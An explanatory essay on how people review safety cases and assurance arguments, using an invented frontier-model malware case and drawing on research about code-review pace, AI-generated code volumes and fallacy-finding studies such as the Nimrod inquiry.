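# How much assurance argument a human reviewer can check

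## What an assurance argument is and what checking one involves

An assurance argument is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety or security. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is being safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, took up the idea in 2024. Some of them now publish risk reports, in which they argue how much catastrophic risk their models pose. These reports serve the same purpose as a safety case.

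*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage process. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator decides whether to go ahead. The system is considered unsafe until the argument is convincing, so the process depends heavily on the reviewer. Checking the argument can mean several different jobs.

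### A small example

Suppose that a company wants to release a model, M, through a chat app, and that the danger under consideration is malware. The company, the model and all the figures here are invented. A very small safety case might look like this:

```
C0  Claim: offering M to the public through the chat app for six
│   months carries an acceptably low risk that somebody uses M to
│   write damaging malware.
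│   W0  Warrant: the app and theft are the only two ways to reach M.
│       C1 deals with the app and C2 with theft.
│
├── C1  Sub-claim: in the app, M refuses almost every request for
│   │   malware.
│   │   W1  Warrant: the testers were more skilled and persistent than
│   │       ordinary users, so M will refuse users at least as often.
│   └── E1  Evidence: report of a test in which 20 outside testers
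│           made 2,000 requests for malware and M refused 1,990.
│           D1  Defeater: unless users split a request into
│               harmless-looking parts.
│
└── C2  Sub-claim: nobody outside the company can copy M from its
    │   servers.
    │   W2  Warrant: the security firm had the skill and time of a
    │       serious thief.
    └── E2  Evidence: report by a security firm that tried for three
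            weeks to steal M and failed.
```

A claim is what the developer asserts, evidence is what the developer offers to support it, and a warrant is the reason the evidence is enough. Without the warrant W1, the test report establishes only that M turned down 1,990 requests from 20 people. Writers of safety cases sometimes leave warrants out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published AI example in which no argument connects the evidence to the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack".

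A defeater is a specific doubt that, if correct, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. Authors often phrase defeaters with "unless". *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small drone whose battery charge "is sufficient to complete the flight", unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to a claim that monitoring will detect all novel cyberattacks within a day. Under this method, a developer must refute a defeater, mitigate it, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. Practitioners decide how small a doubt must be before a developer may accept it. In M's case, the company could rerun the test with split requests, make the app screen whole conversations, or argue that the remaining risk is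 tolerable.

### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

Older safety law mostly consisted of specific rules, many written after a disaster. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, recounts how 204 miners suffocated at Hartley Colliery in 1862 when a broken beam blocked the only shaft. British law then required two outlets for every seam. Such rules work well at preventing repeats of past accidents but do little to prevent new kinds.

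The British nuclear industry began to write safety cases for its designs after the Windscale accident of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens generalised the idea, proposing that whoever creates a risk should control it and that regulations should set goals and leave the methods open. Fatal accidents led other industries to adopt safety cases. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the whole offshore industry. The Health and Safety Executive explained in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) that the regulations put some of Cullen's principal recommendations into law. Railways came under similar rules. Civil aviation kept a different approach. Its guideline for aircraft software, DO-178C,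 lists 71 objectives for the most critical software and mentions an assurance case only as one way to justify an alternative method.

Reportable offshore accidents in the UK fell by more than 75% within a decade of the change, according to Rushby, but it is hard to say how much of that fall safety cases caused. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

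Early safety cases were long narratives, and reviewers struggled to find the argument in them. Tim Kelly and two colleagues reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial cases to "pull out" the reasoning. Attempts to fix this produced two graphical notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, puts claims in rectangles and references to evidence in circles. A parallelogram holds the strategy that links a claim to its sub-claims, as W0 does, and an oval can hold a justification. Claims Argument Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard, has similar parts but puts more weight on the written justification for each step. (CAE users call that justification the "argument", which can be confused with the argument as a whole.) Drawing an argument in either notation does not make it true, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal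 Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) states for GSN.

Papers by Joshua Clymer and colleagues and then by Buhl and colleagues introduced safety cases to frontier AI in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety frameworks. Safety cases appealed because they were flexible. Nobody could write rules that would reliably make a frontier model safe, and developers knew far more about their systems than regulators did, so it seemed sensible to require developers to argue that their systems were safe.

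The drawback of this flexibility is that a custom argument may have no readers outside the company except the regulator, whereas a whole industry scrutinises a shared guideline over many years. This was Rushby's biggest concern about assurance cases, and Buhl and colleagues list limited capacity to review them among the main obstacles for AI. Feakins and colleagues object instead that most AI safety cases justify release by tests on a finished model, while an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development. They would presumably say the same of M's case, whose evidence consists of two tests and includes nothing about how the company trained the model.

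### Four jobs that "checking" can mean

Before checking an argument, the reviewer has to work out what it is. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that reviewers too often have to do "industrial archaeology" to uncover the argument, and that their comments then concern presentation more than content. The group's staged review starts with comprehension, then moves to structural checks, criticism of the argument, and an audit of the evidence. The work after comprehension can be divided into four jobs according to what the reviewer is trying to find out, and M's case could fail at any of them.

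**Does each step follow?** M refused 1,990 of 2,000 requests, so it answered 0.5% of them. If users of the app make 100,000 requests for malware in six months, M will answer about 500 at that rate. So C1 and C2 can both be true while C0 is false. The argument needs a further premise about how many requests will come and how much harm each answer does, as well as a definition of "acceptably low". For comparison, an illustrative case in Buhl and colleagues defines unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of at least one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. A careful reader can find this flaw using only the document and some arithmetic.

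Rushby and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group disagree about how strict the reviewer should be here. Rushby wants every step from sub-claims to a claim to be deductive, so that the claim must be true if the sub-claims are. This would give the reviewer a clear test and move all the uncertainty into the evidence, and formal proof software could help with the steps. The working group regards assurance arguments as generally inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. Its standard gives the example of a driver doing 80 mph, who is evidently speeding until somebody adds that the road is private. In theory someone can always invent such facts, so the group advises judgement in raising them. Rushby's test is easier to apply but harder to meet, and Rushby concedes that its feasibility in practice remains to be seen.

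**Does the evidence support its claim?** Suppose an appendix to the test report shows that all 20 testers wrote in English. C1 applies to every request in the app, whatever the language. The working group calls this a problem of coverage and lists related problems, such as two pieces of evidence that seem independent but start from the same flawed model of the system. A reviewer can notice the gap in M's case just by reading, because the appendix discloses it. To decide whether the gap matters, the reviewer needs either to know how models behave in other languages or to have another test run.

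**Is the evidence what the developer says it is?** Suppose that the company counted refusals with a program that looked for an apology at the start of each answer, and that in 150 of the 1,990 supposed refusals M apologised and then supplied the malware. The true failure rate is then 160 in 2,000, or 8%. The report's arithmetic is correct, and a reviewer can find the error only by reading the log of conversations. Similarly, a reviewer checking a developer's claim to have closed every hazard in a hazard log has to read that log.

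**Is something important missing?** Suppose the company also sells a service that lets business customers train M further on their own examples, and a customer could use it to train the refusals away. That is a third way to reach M, so W0 is false and C0 loses its support, even if C1 and C2 are both true. The document does not mention the service, but the words "only two ways" show a reader where something could be missing. Rushby makes the same point about an argument that an aircraft component is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them, which assumes that there are no other modes. Identifying what is missing takes knowledge from outside the document, in this case of what the company sells.

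Omission is probably the hardest of the four to check, because there is no clear point at which to stop looking for what is missing. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), expects a case to be "demonstrably complete for its intended purpose", which is a demanding standard. Checklists may help a little. Gohar and colleagues sorted published defeaters into seven broad categories for this purpose, but they drew on only six safety arguments and warn that a list built from past cases can miss new risks.

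### Review rate, detection rate and residual flaws

The review rate is the amount of material read per reviewer-hour, in lines, pages or claims. The detection rate is the share of the flaws present that the review finds. A residual flaw is one still present after the review. Suppose M's case is 150 pages long, including the attached reports, and two reviewers spend 15 hours each on it without access to the company's records. Their review rate is five pages per reviewer-hour. If they find the missing premise about the number of requests and the gap in languages, their detection rate is two out of four, or 50%, and the miscounted refusals and the training service are residual flaws.

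The 50% detection rate overstates how well the reviewers did, because the flaws they missed are arguably more serious than the ones they caught. A detection rate counts every flaw equally unless someone decides to weight them, and it can differ widely between the four jobs. In a real review nobody knows how many flaws there are to find, so researchers plant flaws and count how many the reviewers catch. A residual flaw is usually one that nobody has noticed, unlike a residual doubt such as D1, which the developer knows about and has accepted in writing.

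A review rate in pages can also mislead because it leaves out the evidence behind the pages. Reading all 2,000 test conversations at a minute each would take about 33 hours, longer than the whole review. A reviewer who instead read 50 of the supposed refusals, picked at random, would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one of the 150 false ones, and would need less than an hour. The reviewers in this case did not have access to the log, and more hours with the document would not have made up for that.

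### Reading, agreeing and checking

A safety case can be signed off without anyone having read it properly. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalls in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that officials signed off the aircraft's safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The official findings, excerpted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, criticise the military project team for failing to read the manufacturer's reports carefully or otherwise check its work.

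If a reviewer has read an assurance argument, they have given it time and attention. This is worth something, but they may not have tested any of its inferences or opened any logs.

"The reviewer agrees with the conclusion" describes what the reviewer believes about the system, and that belief may not come from the argument. Someone could accept C0 because earlier chat models caused no outbreak of malware, and could be right even if every flaw in M's case remained. Likewise, a reviewer who finds the argument broken need not think M is dangerous. Prior belief also harms the review itself. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to assume from the start that the aircraft was safe and to give the answer the customer wanted. Rushby worries about confirmation bias, the habit of looking for what supports a view already held, and recommends that several reviewers with different outlooks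 propose defeaters for each step and see whether the argument survives them.

"The reviewer checked the argument" is a stronger statement, but it means little without specifying which of the four jobs the reviewer did, and on which parts. Auditors can work hard without doing any of the four. At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector testified that audits had "tended to chase paper trails", and that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. A useful report on M would state that two reviewers tested the step from C1 and C2 to C0, compared E1 with C1, read 50 of the logged refusals, took E2 on trust, and did not look for other ways to reach the model.

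## Setting a reading pace from the evidence on code review

Researchers have measured how reading speed relates to missed flaws more often for code than for any other technical document. Comparable figures for safety cases are scarce, so anyone setting a reading pace for one will probably start from the usual advice for code, which is between 150 and 300 lines an hour. The evidence for that advice is decent, but it comes from particular kinds of code and particular ways of counting.

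### A formal inspection, step by step

Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, describes the classic procedure, which teams at IBM used to inspect programs. A team of four works through five steps. Its members are the program's designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, who runs the inspection and preferably comes from an unrelated project.

1. **Overview.** The team learns what the program is for and how it works. Code inspections can skip this step if the team has already inspected the design.
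2. **Preparation.** Each member studies the material alone, with a checklist and a ranking of the errors that recent inspections found most often. For code, Fagan allows an hour per 125 lines.
3. **Inspection.** One member, usually the coder, paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. The others ask questions. When the team recognises an error, the moderator records its type and severity and the reading continues. Nobody looks for a fix. The pace is about 150 lines an hour.
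4. **Rework.** The author corrects the errors.
5. **Follow-up.** The moderator makes sure that the author has dealt with every one. If the corrections changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

These rates are per hour on the clock. Four people who prepare and then meet spend about 59 person-hours on 1,000 lines, or about 17 lines per person-hour. Someone who takes "150 lines an hour" from Fagan and assigns one person for one hour is using roughly a ninth of the effort behind that rate.

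Fagan estimated the detection rate of inspections by counting the errors that came to light later. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-line program found 38 errors per thousand lines. Testing before acceptance found another 8 per thousand, and no more turned up in the acceptance test or the first six months of use, so the detection rate was 82%. In one case of systems programming (software such as operating systems), the rate was about two thirds. Both figures combine a design inspection with a code inspection, so neither inspection did that well alone. They also leave out errors that nobody ever ran into.

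The Aetna team inspected code at 539 lines an hour, more than three times the pace Fagan gives for systems programming. It still had the higher detection rate, presumably because a business application was easier to follow than an operating system. This shows that a pace measured on one sort of material can be badly wrong for another, though it doesn't show that speed is harmless.

### Does slower reading find more?

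Isolating the effect of review speed requires allowing for differences in the programs and the people. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tried to do this with two sets of data, covering 371 and 246 programs. The programmers had followed the Personal Software Process, in which people log their own time and errors and review their own work before testing it. Kemerer and Paulk used regression and mixed models to separate the effect of review rate from that of individual ability, and found that review rate had a significant effect on the share of defects removed. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, programmers caught more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two thirds in design reviews.

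This is probably the best support for a limit on reading speed, with two reservations. Nobody assigned the programmers a reading speed, so some other difference between slow and fast reviews could explain part of the effect. The programmers were also reading their own code, whereas a stranger has to work out what the author meant before looking for mistakes. Even at the recommended pace, reviews left a large minority of the defects in the code.

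Another much-quoted set of figures comes from SmartBear, which sells review tools and published its own study of code review at Cisco. Over ten months, 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering a total of 3.2 million lines, according to CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the developers used SmartBear's tool and held no meetings. Reviewers found fewer defects per line once a review exceeded about 200 lines. A Dr. Dobb's review of Cohen's book says that developers got the best results at about 300 lines an hour or less, and that their effectiveness fell sharply after about an hour.

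Nobody planted defects in the Cisco code or knew how many it contained. A low count in a large change may mean that the reviewers were tired or that the change was simple. The SmartBear interpretation is plausible because it agrees with other evidence, but the data only show how many defects reviewers found per line, not what fraction of the defects they caught. Reading speeds also varied greatly between reviews, so 300 lines an hour is at most a rough ceiling.

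Adam Porter and colleagues tested whether adding reviewers, the obvious alternative to slowing down, finds more defects. They studied 88 inspections over 18 months in a live project to build a compiler. Teams had one, two or four reviewers, and some inspections used two teams. CIO's *Rethinking software development, testing and inspection* describes the comparison as ranging from a single reviewer to formal Fagan-style inspections. Teams of two found about as many defects as teams of four, so the third and fourth reviewers added work without much benefit.

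The value of the meeting is also in dispute. Fagan thought that preparation mainly taught people the material and that they found most errors in the meeting. According to Tian's summary of later research in *Software Quality Engineering* (2007), people detect most defects while preparing and use the meeting to consolidate them. Tian also prefers systematic reading techniques to ad hoc ones. If the later research is right, someone with a fixed budget should prioritise individual reading and keep meetings short.

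### Long reviews and the last file

Fagan found that most teams detected fewer errors after two hours and recovered after a different activity, so he advised sessions of at most two hours, twice a day. The Cisco figure is stricter, at one hour. Neither figure comes from an experiment that varied session length, but both imply that a reviewer detects fewer errors in the sixth consecutive hour than in the first.

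Attention can also run out within a short review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) started with 219,476 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues can comment on before someone merges them. Review tools usually list the changed files alphabetically, and files near the top received more comments, even after the researchers allowed for factors such as the number of lines added.

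Files near the top might deserve more comments, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people to review a change of five short files, with one planted defect in the first file and another in the last. About half of the participants saw those two files in swapped positions. One defect was a discount rule that omitted customers at membership level 2. It was found by 34 of 56 people (61%) when its file came first and by 18 of 50 (36%) when its file came last. The often-quoted "64%" from this study is the drop in the odds of finding the defect, which is larger than the drop in the share of people who found it.

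The other defect was a missing instruction that made the program calculate a wrong shipping cost. Twenty-six of 50 people found it when its file came first and 24 of 56 when it came last. That difference could easily be due to chance, so position may have mattered for only one of the two defects. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, but most believed that position had made no difference to whether they found the defects. The whole change was only about 250 lines long, which would take little more than an hour to read at the recommended pace.

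Evidence from real projects is weaker. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and checked which files later needed a bug fix. The share needing one rose from 56.7% of files in first position to 61.5% of those in thirtieth. Each extra file in a pull request cut the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%. The differences are small, and a later bug fix is a crude sign of a missed defect because the programmers may have introduced the bug after the review. For someone auditing a review, the more useful finding is that files with more comments were no less likely to need fixing. Comments show where a reviewer was active, but they are poor evidence of what the reviewer missed there or elsewhere.

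### The lighter review that most code gets

Formal inspection stayed rare in industry because developers and organisations complained about the time and cost (Rigby, German and colleagues, *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, 2014). Most companies now use a much lighter process. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's version. A developer sends a change to a colleague, who reads it in a web tool and comments or approves, with no moderator or meeting. The median change had 24 lines, most changes had a single reviewer, and the median review was over in less than four hours.

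Google reduced the effort of code review partly by keeping changes small, so its reviewers seldom faced the long documents that tire people. This method suits a program that grows in small steps, but it is harder to apply to a safety case, because a reviewer who approves C1 and C2 in separate sittings may never check whether together they support C0.

Lighter review also has other purposes, such as spreading knowledge of the code. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which 75% of the defects that reviewers found concerned how easy the code was to maintain, and the rest concerned what the program did. A team can be happy with reviews that catch few serious faults. Many changes also get no visible scrutiny. Of the pull requests that Fregnan and colleagues collected, only 26,685, or about 12%, had a comment from a person.

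### What AI-written code has done to reviewers

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and submit whole changes with little supervision, have greatly increased the amount of code waiting for review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average number of significant lines in a change merged by a person grew by 105.9% in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If the two figures can be multiplied, each developer now produces about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

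Other companies seem to have the same problem. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers, sponsored by a vendor of AI review tools, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) had no such sponsor and drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at one large software company. Developers described more and bigger changes, authors who took less care over their submissions, and fatigue that led to shallow or skipped reviews. Of those who answered, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent. Those who used AI to help them review did not report less difficulty keeping up.

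The strongest evidence on review time comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which covers 718 firms and compares those that adopted coding tools at different dates. Agents raised lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but finished work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a gain of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. A November update extended the data to August 2026, and Woodruff (2026) says in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that the updated results still support the view that people produce code faster than they can read it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also found that AI increased the amount of code written more than the amount of software released, and attributes the difference to human bottlenecks.

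The evidence from public projects is less clear. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests got merged faster than human ones, though the difference was negligible. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026), they took slightly longer. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) may explain the conflict. It found that agents' changes fell into two groups, those that went through instantly and those that failed repeatedly, so the average depends heavily on which projects a researcher samples.

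*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents. In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the human ones had no review. The study's counts put human participation in review at about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. However, about 26% of the human reviewers' comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human work, so a record of human participation may not mean that a person assessed the code.

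The habit of merging agents' work unread may also have been temporary. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked merged pull requests and found that the share of agents' changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14% by early 2026. But for 40.1% of agents' changes, the only reader was the developer who had set the agent to work, while 21.5% of human changes had no independent reader. Agents' work therefore gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

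Studies also disagree about whether agents make reviewers careless. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their effort on detailed comments fell by 22%, while approval of human code in the same projects declined. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, also found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive among 669 developers who worked with agents. But the same happened among 228 developers in projects without agents, which suggests a wider trend and makes it harder to blame the agents.

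Some companies have responded by removing people from part of the review process. Meta's automated system has merged more than 331,000 changes, some of which no person reviewed. These changes cause production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, but the system picks changes that already look safe, so this comparison cannot show that its reviews are as good as a person's. Measuring the accuracy of AI reviewers requires separate tests.

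### From lines of code to claims

Code reviewers can often settle a disagreement by running the code. Anyone who doubts that the discount rule in the experiment was wrong can enter a customer at level 2 and see what the program charges. Reviewers of an assurance argument have no such quick test for C0, the claim that M's risk is acceptably low, or for whether the gap in the testers' languages matters. They can therefore disagree about whether they have found a flaw, which rarely happens with a planted bug.

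Running the program also exposes defects that reviewers miss. A code review that misses half of the defects may be good enough when tests and early users will catch many of the rest. Fagan could calculate the 82% figure only because tests and early users caught defects that the review had missed. A mistaken claim about a rare catastrophe may go unnoticed until the catastrophe happens, and the review may be the last check before release. A detection rate that is good enough for a software team could therefore be far too low for a safety case. Reviewers will also get little feedback on how well they are doing unless someone plants flaws or uses the overlap between two reviewers' findings to estimate how many flaws both missed.

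Converting a code review rate into a reading pace also means assuming that a page holds a certain number of lines, say 40, and that a line of argument takes as long to check as a line of code. On those assumptions, 200 lines an hour becomes five pages an hour, which is the pace of the two reviewers who missed the worst flaws in M's case. The first assumption can be corrected by counting lines, but no study of code review supports the second. The warrant W0, about the ways to reach M, takes up two lines but could need hours of checking, while a page describing the company's history might need a minute. A schedule for reviewing a safety case should allot time to each claim and its evidence, and use the page count to check that nobody is skimming.

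The findings about readers probably transfer better, since fatigue and uneven attention aren't unique to programmers. Sessions of one or two hours are a sensible default. Two reviewers of M's case could start from opposite ends, so that the argument about theft doesn't come last for both. Fagan's rule that somebody must paraphrase each step aloud would quickly expose a missing warrant, and the rule against discussing fixes would keep the developer from using the meeting to defend the document.

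Slower reading very likely finds more flaws in a safety case too, but the right pace is unknown. Fagan advised teams to use the published rates only for their first schedules and then replace them with rates from their own records. Someone commissioning a review could likewise set the pace from a trial, by planting several flaws of different kinds in a sample chapter, having reviewers read it at different speeds, and choosing the fastest pace at which they still catch the serious flaws.

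## Finding faulty reasoning in a safety case

Slower reading helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for. Most faults in a safety case are errors of reasoning, such as a premise that is irrelevant to its claim or a word whose meaning changes between chapters. Engineers have had a step-by-step procedure for finding these errors since 2007, but there is little evidence about how many of them reviewers find.

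### Taking an argument apart in order

The procedure comes from Tim Kelly of the University of York, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's staged review follows much the same order. The reviewer first recovers the argument from the text by marking the claims, evidence and warrants. The reviewer then checks the argument's structure to make sure that every claim has support and that no claim supports itself through a loop. Neither step requires the reviewer to judge whether the system is safe.

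The reviewer then tests each inference by supposing that everything beneath a claim is true and asking whether the claim could still be false. In an example from Yuan and Kelly, the claim is that a certain hazard cannot occur. One sub-claim is that formal analysis rules out the conditions for the hazard, and the other is that extensive testing has never produced it. The claim holds if the analysis is right, but testing alone could never establish it, because the hazard might turn up in the next test. The formal analysis is therefore the report to read most carefully when the reviewer later weighs the evidence.

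The last step is to look for counter-evidence, such as incident records or failed tests that the developer left out. The reviewer has to search outside the document for it, and this step is probably the easiest to drop when time runs short.

Kelly warned that a badly presented case uses up the reviewer's effort on the first step, working out what the argument is. Suppose the two reviewers of M's safety case, who had 30 hours for 150 pages, spent half that time on this step. They would then have to criticise the case at ten pages an hour instead of five. A helpful reviewer who reconstructs the argument may also supply a missing warrant without noticing, and then assess a better argument than the one the developer made. It is usually safer to send the document back and ask the developer to state the argument.

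Some assessors also write their own argument. *Safety Argumentation for a Nuclear Reactor Protection System* (Gao, Karpati and colleagues, 2023) describes an assessor who starts from the claim that the shutdown system's surroundings will not interfere with its ability to shut the reactor down. No applicant would put this claim at the top of a safety case. The assessor breaks it into parts, compares the result with what the applicant submitted, and agrees, disagrees or asks for more information on each point. Two teams would probably build different arguments from the same material, so a mismatch is a reason to ask a question and doesn't prove that the applicant made a mistake.

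An argument can also have the right parts and still fail on a detail. Gao and colleagues give the example of Fukushima, where the operators knew about the tsunami risk and had built a seawall, but underestimated how high the water could rise. A reviewer who only checked that the safety case covered tsunamis would have passed it.

### Two reviewers, three safety cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) describes how two people independently reviewed the same safety cases. The researchers collected eight published safety arguments and chose three that a reader without specialist knowledge could follow. One argued that aircraft over Europe could safely fly with less vertical distance between them, and another that a layer of clay in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste. The third was a preliminary case for running European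 airspace as a single system.

Two of the researchers reviewed the safety cases. Both knew the basics of fallacies from philosophy, though reviewer A had more experience with logic. Each highlighted any reasoning that seemed faulty and wrote a note explaining the problem. They then combined their notes and agreed on which ones described real fallacies. In the two aviation cases, they read only the argument diagrams.

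| Safety case | Pages read | Marked by A | Marked by B | Distinct fallacies | Marked by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | 9 | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Waste repository | 22 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

(The reviewers later decided that one of A's three notes on the waste repository concerned sound reasoning, which is why the total is two.)

The reviewers agreed even less on the vertical separation argument than the table suggests. Fifteen of the 29 fallacies were instances of one faulty inference. Reviewer A marked the first few and ignored the rest, while B marked them all. If we count that inference only once, A found 12 flaws and B found four, and it was the only flaw both found.

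They did worst on ambiguous language. In the vertical separation case, each reviewer marked two instances, with no overlap. In the whole airspace case, A marked two and B marked six, including both of A's. In total, they marked ten different instances and independently agreed on two. Perhaps a reader who has settled on one meaning of a phrase doesn't notice that it has another.

Both reviewers did catch the main structural flaw in the whole airspace case. Its claim that the airspace was safe was based only on each region being safe, and it left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft to a controller in the next. The step from C1 and C2 to C0 in M's case has a similar weakness. Perhaps reviewers agree more easily about a missing step than about an unclear word, although two short diagrams are very little evidence.

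The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed. In the whole airspace case, B found four of A's ten flaws, which suggests that B found about 40% of all the flaws. If B's eight flaws were 40% of the total, there were about 20, including six that neither reviewer found. The same calculation for vertical separation, with the repeated inference counted once, gives 48 flaws, of which the reviewers missed 33. But that total depends on a single shared flaw, and a second would have halved it. The method also assumes that both reviewers were looking for the same sorts of flaw. A and B seem to have had different interests, which would make the estimates too high.

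Greenwell and colleagues expected to find fallacies, had only two reviewers, and did not set out to measure agreement. They did not report how long the reading took, so their study can't provide a review rate. They also judged the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe. Still, relying on either reviewer alone would have missed many of the flaws the pair found in the aviation cases. This is a better reason to hire a second reviewer than anything in the research on code inspection.

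The researchers turned their findings into a list of 33 fallacies, sorted into eight groups by the kind of argument in which they occur. They suggest checking first for circular reasoning, then for irrelevant premises, appeals to authority or standard practice, statistical fallacies, assertions without evidence, and finally vague or shifting terms. They left out the fallacies of formal logic because software can check purely deductive steps. The reviewers did so badly on ambiguous language that it might be worth checking for it first and having each reviewer write down what the key terms mean before comparing notes.

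### How the Nimrod safety case failed

A reviewer would not have needed much training in logic to find the flaw that mattered in the Nimrod safety case, in which the aircraft was judged safe. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the official finding that the safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases and the Ministry of Defence's project team wrote the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

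Design decisions and modifications since the 1960s had left fuel close to pipes at 400 degrees in RAF Nimrod XV230, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The safety case missed the danger from the hot duct and from a modification for air-to-air refuelling, and it did not address the missing fire suppression. The official summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that proper skill and care would have exposed these risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

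The failure happened mainly because the people involved thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. A reviewer could have tested this argument from a track record like any other inference. Thirty years without a catastrophic fire is good evidence only if conditions stay the same, but the aircraft were ageing, maintenance was getting harder, and the RAF was using them much more heavily. The history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s was also counter-evidence, but people had come to regard the leaks as normal.

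Checking the structure would also have helped, because even a reader who knows nothing about aircraft can notice that a safety case has left many of its risks open. Haddon-Cave found that none of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base, who knew the aircraft, had helped to write the safety case, and that very few had heard of it.

Haddon-Cave also criticised military safety cases in general for giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and for padding that gave documents a "thud factor". He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the armed services write them with help from front-line staff instead of paying consultants. Defence Equipment & Support recounts that the Ministry of Defence set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. The regulator's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on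 Nimrod and on an article by Kelly. One of Kelly's pitfalls is that organisations often have people who can build a safety case but nobody with the skill to challenge it.

### What a regulator can cover in five years

A large regulator can put far more effort into a review. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design proposed for Britain, ran from January 2017 to February 2022, longer than it took to write the Nimrod safety case. That period includes time spent waiting for the company to answer questions or submit more documents, so it doesn't measure how long the reviewers spent reading.

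Even so, the Office for Nuclear Regulation did not check everything. Its report on internal hazards (dangers such as fire that start inside the plant) describes a detailed assessment "on a sampling basis" that covered every level of the safety case. Outside contractors reviewed key parts. The inspectors accepted the company's work on these hazards, but whoever builds the plant must still finish identifying and justifying the protective measures at the detailed design stage.

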